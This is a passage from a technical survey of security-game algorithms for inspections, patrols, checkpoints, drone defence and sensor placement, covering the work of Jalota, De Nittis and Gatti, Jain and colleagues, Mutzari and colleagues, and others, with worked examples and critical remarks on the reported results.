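This jump makes the administrator's problem NP-hard, even if everyone at the same location is alike. Jalota and colleagues proved this with a reduction from the partition problem. Each number in the list becomes a location whose benefit equals the number and whose threshold is the number divided by the total. The administrator has one inspector who works half the time. For the numbers 2, 3 and 5, the inspector can stop all cheating at the first two locations, for a benefit of 5. For 3, 3 and 4, no set of locations uses exactly half of an inspector. The best plan stops cheating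 at the third location and spends the remaining tenth of the inspector's time at one of the others, for a benefit of 4.3. The benefit can reach half the total only if the numbers can be split evenly. (The published reduction adds one more location, but the main idea is the same.)

Jalota and colleagues also gave a simple algorithm:

1. Rank the locations by benefit per unit of inspection, counting only what the administrator can afford at each.
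2. Go down the list, bringing each location up to its threshold until the inspectors run out.
3. Compare this plan with the best plan that spends everything on a single location, and keep the better one.

The result is always at least half as good as the optimum. With one extra inspector, it is at least as good as the best plan without the extra inspector. Both guarantees follow from an easier problem in which the benefit rises in a straight line from zero to p at the threshold. The greedy ranking is optimal for this problem, so its value there is at least that of the true optimum, and it leaves at most one location short of its threshold. The completed locations and the unfinished one are together worth at least the optimum, so one of these two parts is worth at least half of it. One extra inspector is always enough to finish the last location.

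An administrator who can hire one more inspector may therefore have little reason to look for an exact solution. Jalota and colleagues also gave a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum with a small fraction of an extra inspector, but it is much slower. Its running time grows with the eleventh power of the number of locations when the guarantee is 90% of the optimum.

The half guarantee holds even when people at the same location differ in how much they gain from cheating. By contrast, in the games with several attacker types in the section on uncertain aims, it is NP-hard even to come within a small fixed margin of the best payoff. Coverage at one target in those games could push an attacker to another, whereas coverage at one location here has no effect elsewhere. If drivers could respond to inspections by parking illegally in the next street, the guarantee would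 no longer apply.

### Enforcement for money

A police force that instead wants to maximise revenue from fines should never raise coverage above the threshold, because it earns nothing where cheating has stopped. If everyone at each location is alike, the best plan is to bring locations up to their thresholds one by one, starting with those that have the most offenders. At the threshold, people are indifferent and, by the tie-breaking rule, continue to cheat. If people at the same location have different thresholds, revenue drops each time a group stops cheating, and maximising it is NP-hard. A similar greedy method still guarantees half of the maximum.

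Jalota and colleagues suggest that a government could pay the police a share of the benefit from preventing offences. In simulations of queue-jumping at 448 stands in Mumbai, with invented numbers of offenders and gains, a force that cared only about fines achieved a small fraction of the possible benefit. In one setting, paying the police half the benefit raised the total to about 86% of what the greedy method achieves when it aims for the benefit directly, but the government would keep only half of that total. Higher fines worsened the conflict between collecting fines and preventing offences, because they made it more profitable for the police to let offences continue.

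The study of parking at Stanford University used data from nine car parks between September 2022 and March 2023. A driver without a permit pays a fine of $45. The university keeps the permit income, but fines go to the county sheriff's department, so the university has a reason to prefer compliance. Jalota and colleagues estimated that their method would raise permit income by about $300,000 a year, or 2%, with the same total amount of inspection.

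This figure comes from a simulation, and nobody has tested the new patrols. The data included how often officers visited each car park and how many fines they issued there, but not how drivers respond to a change in enforcement. The simulation assumes that the share of drivers without a permit falls exponentially as inspections become more frequent, and it fits each curve to a single observed point. It also assumes that the same car occupies each space all day. Under the new plan, permit income reaches 98.7% of its maximum, which means existing patrols already achieve nearly 97%. The method therefore closes more than half of a small gap.

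In a second simulation, strategic drivers buy a permit only if the expected fine is higher than its price, while the others always buy one. If every driver is strategic, the new plan brings in almost twice as much permit income as the existing patrols. The gain thus depends heavily on how many drivers are strategic, which cannot be determined from the data.

### A total budget for many rounds

A defender may have to make a fuel or overtime budget last a whole year while facing different attackers each day. Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023), in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, studied this problem as an application of a general theory of learning with limited resources. A shorter version appeared in 2022.

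The game lasts T rounds, and the defender knows the payoffs of every possible attacker type. In each round, the defender commits to a mixed strategy without knowing which type it will face. The attacker observes this strategy and responds optimally. The defender then learns the attacker's type and pays for the deployment. The total cost over all rounds must stay within a budget B.

The algorithm puts a price on the budget and adjusts it as the game goes on:

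1. Choose a mixed strategy, favouring those that would have done well in past rounds after subtracting the price of the resources they use.
2. Observe the attacker's type, and work out how every other strategy would have done against it.
3. Raise the price if the chosen strategy costs more than B/T on average, and lower it if it costs less.

If the budget runs out, the defender deploys nothing for the remaining rounds. A rising price makes the budget unlikely to run out long before the last round.

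The guarantee depends on how the attackers arrive. The costs and payoffs in each round are scaled to between 0 and 1, and ρ is B/T, the budget per round.

| Attacker types | Comparison | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from a fixed distribution | the best policy that knows the distribution | a total shortfall that grows roughly with √T |
| Any sequence, fixed in advance | the best single mixed strategy | at least a fraction ρ of its payoff, less a term that grows roughly with √T |

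With random types, making the game a hundred times as long makes the total shortfall about ten times as large, so the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. The defender eventually does almost as well per round as if it had known the distribution from the start.

With an arbitrary sequence, the defender can't know how much of the budget to save. Spending freely may leave nothing for a wave of dangerous attackers near the end, while saving is wasteful if they never come. If the budget is 250 for 1,000 rounds, then ρ is 1/4, and the algorithm guarantees about a quarter of the payoff of the best fixed strategy. The same algorithm gives both guarantees, and the defender doesn't need to know whether the sequence is random or arbitrary. If the types are random but their distribution varies from round to round, the limit on the shortfall rises in proportion to the total distance between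 the rounds' distributions and one fixed reference distribution, so a few unusual rounds raise it only slightly but a lasting shift can raise it a lot.

Both guarantees require a budget that grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. The defender must also be able to do nothing, which uses none of the budget and gives a payoff of zero, the lowest possible. This assumption about payoffs is restrictive in a general-sum game, because an attack on an undefended system is not always the defender's worst outcome.

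The main practical obstacle is the number of strategies that the algorithm has to track. Celli and colleagues proved that a finite set of mixed strategies is enough. Each combination of responses by the attacker types is optimal for a region of mixed strategies with flat sides, and only the corners of these regions matter. With K types, n targets and N possible deployments, their bound on the number of corners is

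(K·n²)^(N − 1).

For three types, four targets and five deployments, this number is about 5 million, and with ten deployments it is about 10¹⁵. The shortfall stays moderate because it depends only on the number's logarithm, but an algorithm that updates a weight for every corner would be far too slow.

### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

Celli and colleagues assume that each attacker chooses the best response for the current round. An attacker who expects to return may do better by pretending to have different aims. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) studied defenders who try to learn an attacker's payoffs from its responses. They found that a deceptive attacker usually leads the defender to a maximin strategy, which maximises the defender's worst-case payoff and can be computed without learning anything about the attacker.

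The terminal and car park from the section on uncertain aims show how this can happen. If the target attacked is unguarded, the defender loses 10 at the terminal or 2 at the car park, and a thief gains 1 or 4. Suppose the thief pretends to gain whatever the defender loses.

| | Coverage of terminal | Coverage of car park | Thief's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief responds honestly | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
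| Thief pretends | 0.83 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

The defender believes the game is zero-sum and moves most of the coverage to the terminal. This makes the two targets equally attractive under the thief's pretended payoffs, so the thief can attack the car park without revealing the deception.

Gan and colleagues counter this deception by having the defender commit in advance to a policy that specifies which strategy it will use for each set of payoffs it might learn. The attacker chooses which payoffs to fake with this policy in mind, and the defender designs the policy to make deception less profitable. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the optimal policy, and a heuristic for cases where the attacker's possible payoffs are infinite in number or completely unknown. In their experiments, both did significantly better than approaches that ignored deception.

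## 2018 to 2026: coordinated attacks that unfold across a network

In the games so far, the defender's guards take positions before an attack and stay there. If they can move once an attack has begun, the attacker can use a first attack to draw them away from the target of a second. De Nittis and Gatti studied this problem in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018). They had in mind the Paris attacks of November 2015, when terrorists struck six places across the city.

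### One patroller and several alarms

In this model, a patroller moves through a network one step per turn. An attack on target t succeeds unless she reaches t within d(t) turns. Every attack sets off an alarm that identifies its target. The attacker has k attacks, can launch them together or one after another, and watches the patroller throughout. The game is zero-sum, and the defender loses the value of each target where an attack succeeds.

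As in chess, each side sees everything the other does, so neither needs to randomise and coverage probabilities are not needed. With a single attack, the patroller should wait at a well-chosen spot and take the shortest route to the alarm.

If several alarms go off at once, she must also choose the order in which to respond. Suppose she is two turns from target X and three from target Y, and the targets are four turns apart. She has seven turns to reach X and four to reach Y. Going to X first would get her to Y after six turns, which is too late, but going to Y first would get her to X after seven turns, just in time.

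Deciding whether any route reaches all k targets in time is NP-hard, even if the network is a tree. Ten targets can be visited in 3.6 million different orders. A dynamic program avoids trying them all by recording, for each subset of the targets and each possible last stop, the earliest time the defender can finish visiting the subset with every target reached in time. For ten targets this takes about 5,000 entries. De Nittis and Gatti use a dynamic program whose running time grows no faster than 2^k·k⁵ for a given starting point and set of targets. To find the best place to wait, a solver has to repeat the calculation for every position and every set of k targets. The total running time is polynomial in the size of the network if k is fixed, but exponential in k.

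Attacks in sequence can do more damage than simultaneous ones. Suppose two targets are at opposite ends of a road four steps long, and an attack on either takes four turns. If both attacks start together, a patroller waiting at one end can stop the attack there immediately and reach the other end just in time. But if the attacker starts with only the far end, the patroller has to leave immediately to save it. After her first step, the attacker attacks the end she left. She needs three more turns to reach the far end and four to come back, so she loses one of the targets.

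The threat of a second attack can also make the shortest route a mistake. In one of De Nittis and Gatti's examples, the first alarm is three steps away and the patroller has five turns to get there. The direct route takes her too far from a second target, while a four-step route lets her save both no matter when the second attack comes.

Their PathFinder algorithm finds such routes when there are two attacks. For each position and time on the way to the first alarm, it finds the second attack that would be worst for the defender at that moment, using the dynamic program for simultaneous attacks with the first deadline shortened. It then chooses the path with the best worst case. Its running time is proportional to the fifth power of the number of positions. For k attacks, the number of subproblems can grow as the number of positions raised to the power k². With 20 positions, that is about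 5 × 10¹¹ subproblems for three attacks and 3 × 10³² for five.

### When the patroller cannot count the attackers

The patroller's best plan depends on k, which she would rarely know. If she expects too few attacks, she may chase a decoy and leave valuable targets open. If she expects too many, she may ignore the first alarms to guard her most valuable target against an attack that never comes. De Nittis and Gatti proved that misjudging k by one in either direction can make her lose almost everything she could have saved.

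They also looked for rules that don't use k. Suppose the first alarm comes from a remote target, and several other targets are close to the patroller. If this is the only attack, a patroller who ignores it saves nothing. If k − 1 attacks on the nearby targets follow, a patroller who responded to the first alarm saves one target instead of k − 1. So no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 1/(k − 1) of what a patroller who knew k would save.

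On a family of networks like this one, the patroller does better if she tosses a coin at each alarm to decide whether to respond. With three attacks, she saves on average at least 0.75 of what she could have saved if she had known k, compared with 0.5 under a deterministic rule. With ten attacks, the figures are 0.22 and 0.11. (The article gives 0.87 for three attacks because its sum has an extra term.) De Nittis and Gatti did not prove that the coin toss does as well on other networks.

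### Why coverage probabilities fail on routes

If the attacker can't see where today's guards are, the defender has to randomise again. After the 2008 attacks, the Mumbai police began to schedule a limited number of checkpoints on the city's roads. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues modelled this as a zero-sum game in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (2011). The attacker picks a route from an entry point to a target and succeeds if the route has no checkpoint.

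When a route includes several roads, the chance of stopping the attacker depends on which checkpoints are in place on the same day. Suppose three parallel roads lead from the coast to a target worth 1 to the attacker, and a single road continues from there to a target worth 2. The police have two checkpoints. An earlier method called RANGER uses only the coverage probability of each road and adds these probabilities along a route. It gives each parallel road a coverage of 0.6 and the last road 0.2, and predicts that the attacker will get 0.4.

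But on days when one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on one of the parallel roads. Some routes to the far target then have two checkpoints, and the second adds nothing.

| | Both checkpoints on parallel roads | One on the last road | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANGER, as predicted | 80% of days | 20% of days | 0.40 |
| RANGER, in fact | 80% of days | 20% of days | 0.53 |
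| Optimal plan | 67% of days | 33% of days | 0.44 |

(The article gives the attacker's payoff against RANGER's plan as at least 0.8, but its general formula gives 0.53.) RANGER's error grows with the value of the far target. If that target is worth 100, the attacker gets about 17 against RANGER's plan, while a defender who always guards the last road can hold the attacker to 2/3.

### The double oracle method

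An exact method therefore has to work with whole deployments and whole routes, and there are far too many to list. In a network of 20 junctions with a road between every two, five checkpoints allow about 2 billion deployments, and there are more than 10¹⁸ routes. Jain and colleagues use the double oracle method, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003:

1. Start with a few deployments and a few routes.
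2. Solve the small zero-sum game that contains only these, using an LP.
3. Find the defender's best response to the attacker's current mixed strategy, among all possible deployments. Do the same for the attacker, among all possible routes.
4. Add any response that improves on the current solution and return to step 2. If neither side can improve, stop.

The double oracle method expands both sides' lists of actions, whereas column generation, which solved the daily-budget game, adds only deployments. When the double oracle method stops, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's among all possible actions, so the two form an equilibrium of the full game. The method must stop eventually, because in the worst case it lists every action.

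In the example, roads 1 to 3 are the parallel roads and road 4 is the last one. Suppose the defender's list starts with two deployments, checkpoints on roads 1 and 2 or on roads 3 and 4. The attacker's list starts with two routes, road 1 to the near target or roads 3 and 4 to the far one. In the game limited to these lists, the defender uses the first deployment a third of the time, and the attacker gets 2/3. No other route would give the attacker more. But checkpoints on roads 1 and 3 would stop both of the attacker's listed routes, so the method adds that deployment to the defender's list and continues.

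The best responses also put a limit on how far the current solution can be from the optimum. In this round, the attacker can get at most 2/3 against the defender's mixture, and the attacker's own mixture guarantees only 0. The value of the game, 4/9, lies between these bounds. In one test on a network of 50 junctions, the gap between the bounds was at most 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds, whereas finding the exact optimum took 310.

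Step 3 needs a best-response oracle for each side, and Jain and colleagues proved that computing either best response is NP-hard. The defender has to choose a few roads that together block the routes with the greatest total weight. Each road blocks a set of routes, so set cover is a special case of the defender's problem.

The attacker's problem is at least as hard as satisfiability. The proof turns a formula into a network that the attacker crosses in stages. For each clause, the attacker takes a road marked with one of the clause's literals (variables or their negations). For each variable, the attacker then takes a road marked with either the variable or its negation. Each day, the defender picks a literal uniformly at random and blocks every road marked with it. With n variables there are 2n literals, and every route uses at least n of them, so the attacker fails at least half the time.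 The attacker fails exactly half the time on a route that uses only n literals, which means it never uses both a variable and its negation. Such a route exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Mixed-integer programs can still solve both problems on moderately large road networks. The table gives the running times of Jain and colleagues' program, RUGGED, on maps of southern Mumbai.

| | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
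|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 junctions | 1 second | 6 seconds | 23 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 129 junctions | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 8 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 252 junctions | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 34 minutes | 9.5 hours |

The largest of these games has at least 10¹² routes and about 10¹⁰ deployments, but the attacker takes only one route and the game is zero-sum.

### Drones over a city

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) combines several attackers, movement and general-sum payoffs. Earlier models of sequential attacks by Thanh Nguyen and others had a single attacker, and the first methods for solving them handled only two strikes.

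In the drone game, A attack drones and D defence drones fly over a network of targets. Each attack drone carries a payload for P strikes and enough battery for B steps, whether it moves or hovers. A defence drone destroys any attack drone it meets. Before the first strike, neither side knows where the other's drones are. After an attack drone's first strike, the defender can track it and send defence drones after it.

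The defender commits to a mixture of complete plans, each giving the drones' starting positions and a rule for every later move. The attacker knows the mixture and chooses a fixed flight path and a list of strikes for each drone. Unlike the attacker in De Nittis and Gatti's game, this one can't react to the defender's moves.

If the battery lasts only one step, each attack drone can strike only where it starts. The game is then the same as the 2011 game with several attacks, so Mutzari and colleagues conclude that it is NP-hard too. They are right, but the original knapsack proof doesn't quite apply, because it uses guards who don't reduce the defender's loss from an attack. Here a defence drone at the target prevents the whole loss. More coverage therefore reduces the expected loss there gradually until the attacker turns to another target, and then the loss there drops to zero. The inspectors'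 problem that Jalota and colleagues studied has the same structure, and their reduction from partition also works here if one adds enough nearly worthless targets for the attacker to turn to.

Movement also makes the problem harder. Even with no defence, deciding whether a single attack drone can hit every target on one battery is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of finding a path that visits every point of a network exactly once.

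### How S2D2 divides the problem

Mutzari and colleagues' algorithm, S2D2, has three steps.

The algorithm divides the city into neighbourhoods. It ignores targets worth no more than some value δ to the attacker and groups the rest so that a drone can't fly from one group to a valuable target in another on a single battery. A binary search looks for the smallest δ that gives a suitable division. If no δ works, the algorithm clusters the targets by location and by how much the defender would lose in an attack there.

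For each neighbourhood, the algorithm solves a game between one attack drone and one defence drone. The defender may not have a drone in every neighbourhood, so the algorithm solves this game for several values of λ, the probability that a defence drone is present. It uses one LP for each attack route, as in the basic Stackelberg method. To limit the number of routes, it drops any that would earn the attacker less than a fraction 1 − λ of the best possible gain even with no defence. If too many remain, it takes a random sample.

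**S2D2 then allocates drones to neighbourhoods.** It treats each neighbourhood as a target in a game with A attacks and D guards, but the payoffs may not be linear in λ. Suppose a bold route earns the attacker 10 if no defence drone is present and 0 otherwise, while a cautious route earns 6 either way. The attacker's payoff falls from 10 to 6 as λ rises from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 6 because the attacker switches to the cautious route. S2D2 approximates such curves with straight segments and solves a mixed-integer program similar to the one derived earlier for several attacks.

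### What the guarantee requires

S2D2 has a proven error bound if the division into N neighbourhoods meets four conditions:

1. No drone can reach a valuable target from outside its neighbourhood on one battery.
2. N is more than four times the number of drones on either side, and one drone can take roughly as much from any undefended neighbourhood as from any other, to within a quarter.
3. One attack drone can take nearly everything of value in its neighbourhood, so that sending a second there gains almost nothing.
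4. One defence drone reduces the attacker's gain in a neighbourhood to less than 3/(64N) of what it would be without a defence, and the defender's loss to less than about 3/(8N).

The first three conditions give both sides a reason to spread out their drones and keep them where they started. The error is then at most 2·A·P·δ + 2ε′, where ε′ is the error in the one-against-one games. The first term is twice what the attacker would gain by using every strike on a target worth δ.

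The fourth condition is extremely strict. With four drones on each side, there must be at least 17 neighbourhoods, so one defence drone must limit the attacker to less than 0.28% of the undefended gain. But an attack drone can start at a valuable target and strike before the defender knows it is there. If a neighbourhood has two equally valuable targets, the defence drone can be at only one of them, and the attacker gets at least a quarter of the undefended gain. A short calculation shows that, with four strikes per drone, the condition can hold only if the best target in each neighbourhood is worth more than 300 times as much to the attacker as the next best, in which case there would be little need to model movement.

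The bound also assumes that the attacker accepts slightly less than the best available payoff when that helps the defender. At the airport with two terminals, an attacker who switched targets to gain an extra 0.01 raised the defender's loss from 1 to 100.

### Results on 80 cities

The evidence for S2D2 is therefore experimental. Mutzari and colleagues used street maps of 80 cities, each with between about 2,000 and 277,000 points, and drew the targets' values at random so that a few were very high. Each side usually had four drones, with batteries for six steps and payloads for four strikes. There were eight times as many neighbourhoods as defence drones.

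The baseline allocates defence drones to neighbourhoods in proportion to the possible losses there. It starts each drone at a random point and sends it towards the closest threatened target it can reach before the attacker. On average, the defender's expected loss was 2.84 times as high with the baseline as with S2D2. S2D2 took about 15 times as long as the baseline, and it took three and a half hours for the largest city.

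S2D2's advantage was smaller in six cities where security experts had rated the importance of different places. Its result was 34% better on average, but the baseline did better in one city. When S2D2 used ten values of λ instead of three, it did better in all six.

The baseline is weak, however, because a defence drone that starts at a random point and can fly only six steps will rarely be close enough to help. One city in the study had about 29,000 points, or roughly 900 for each of 32 neighbourhoods. Both defences also faced an attacker whose plans came from S2D2, and an attacker who ignored the division into neighbourhoods might have done more damage. Mutzari and colleagues did not compare S2D2 with an optimal strategy, so the results don't show how much better a defence could be.

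Battery life limits S2D2 more than city size does. In a case study of one city, S2D2 took up to 17 minutes when the battery lasted seven steps or fewer and 66 minutes when it lasted eight, because the number of possible flight paths grows exponentially with battery life.

### Sensors against several intruders

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, which contains the short hardness proof for a budget and several attacks, returns to static defences. The defender places sensors on the links of a network, within limits on cost, computing capacity and false alarms. The attacker can send one intruder to each target by any route. Utility is additive, and the attacker skips any target with a negative expected payoff.

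An attacker who can see the actual deployment can easily find the best attack. An intruder's chance of passing all the sensors on a route is the product of the chances of passing each one. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the safest route is a shortest path when each link with detection probability p has length −log(1 − p). Standard software finds such paths almost instantly.

Choosing the best deployment is NP-hard, even if all sensors are perfect and cost the same. The proof uses the clique problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a network contains r points that are all linked to each other. Suppose each target has 11 links, some to other targets and the rest to routes from the attacker's starting point. To protect three targets, the defender has to put a sensor on every link that leads into the group. This takes 33 sensors if none of the three are linked to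 each other, and each link between two of them reduces this number by two. With 27 sensors, the defender can protect three targets only if all three are linked to each other.

If the attacker sees only the defender's mixed strategy, even finding the best route is NP-hard. Suppose a route has two stages, and at each stage the intruder goes left or right. The defender tosses a coin and puts perfect sensors either on both left branches or on both right branches. An intruder who stays on one side succeeds half the time, and one who changes sides never succeeds. Multiplying the chances for each branch would wrongly give every route a one-in-four chance, and no fixed set of link lengths can represent the true chances. Computing the defender's best response to a mixed attack is also NP-hard, by a reduction from maximum coverage, and so is computing the optimal Stackelberg strategy, by the reduction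 from knapsack described earlier.

### RADAR and RGR

The 2026 report offers two heuristics. RADAR looks for a good single deployment:

1. Put the strongest sensor on every link, even if this breaks the limits.
2. Downgrade or remove one sensor at a time until the deployment is within all the limits. At each step, choose the change that does most to bring the deployment within the limits for the least harm to the defender's payoff.
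3. Try upgrading each sensor, repairing the result as in step 2, and try swapping the sensors on two links. Make the best change and repeat until none helps.

RGR is a double oracle method for mixed strategies that uses heuristics instead of exact best responses. One of these, RADAR, proposes new deployments for the defender. For the attacker, RGR collects the safest routes against each deployment in the current mixture and the shortest routes under averaged link lengths, then computes the true chance of success on each. In 1,000 tests on small networks, with eight of these shortest routes as candidates for each target, this search found the attacker's exact best response 992 times.

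When RGR stops, its heuristics may have missed a better action. For Stackelberg strategies, even exact oracles would not rule out a better strategy for the defender, because each possible attack has its own LP and an attack not yet on the list might lead to one.

The report compares both heuristics with exact solutions on networks of four to eight points. RADAR was tested on 3,500 cases and RGR on 500 for each type of equilibrium. The gaps in the table are percentages of the range between the defender's best and worst possible payoffs.

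| | RADAR, mean gap | RADAR, largest gap | RGR, mean for Nash | RGR, mean for Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond network, 4 points | 0.22 | 3.3 | 2.058 | 2.058 |
| Diamond network, 7 points | 2.02 | 9.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random network, 6 points | 7.11 | 40.7 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Random network, 7 points | 5.07 | 45.5 | 0.231 | 0.064 |
| Random network, 8 points | 3.78 | 48.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 3.64 | 48.4 | 0.466 | 0.433 |

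RADAR found an optimal deployment in 47% of cases. A greedy method that starts with no sensors and adds the most useful one at each step had a mean gap of 43%. But on each kind of random network, RADAR did much worse than its average in at least one case, with a gap of more than 40%.

The four-point network accounts for about nine tenths of both of RGR's averages. The figure for Nash equilibrium does not measure error, because the two methods may have found different equilibria with different payoffs.

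Listing every deployment on these small networks took less than a tenth of a second on average, so they don't need a heuristic. The report has no exact solutions for networks of nine and ten points, where the only check was whether RGR's own heuristics found further improvements. On random networks with ten points, the Nash version finished in 87 of 100 runs, and the improvements it found but did not use were on average over 200 times as large as with nine points. The small average gaps are therefore not evidence that either heuristic comes close to the optimum on a network the size of southern Mumbai's.
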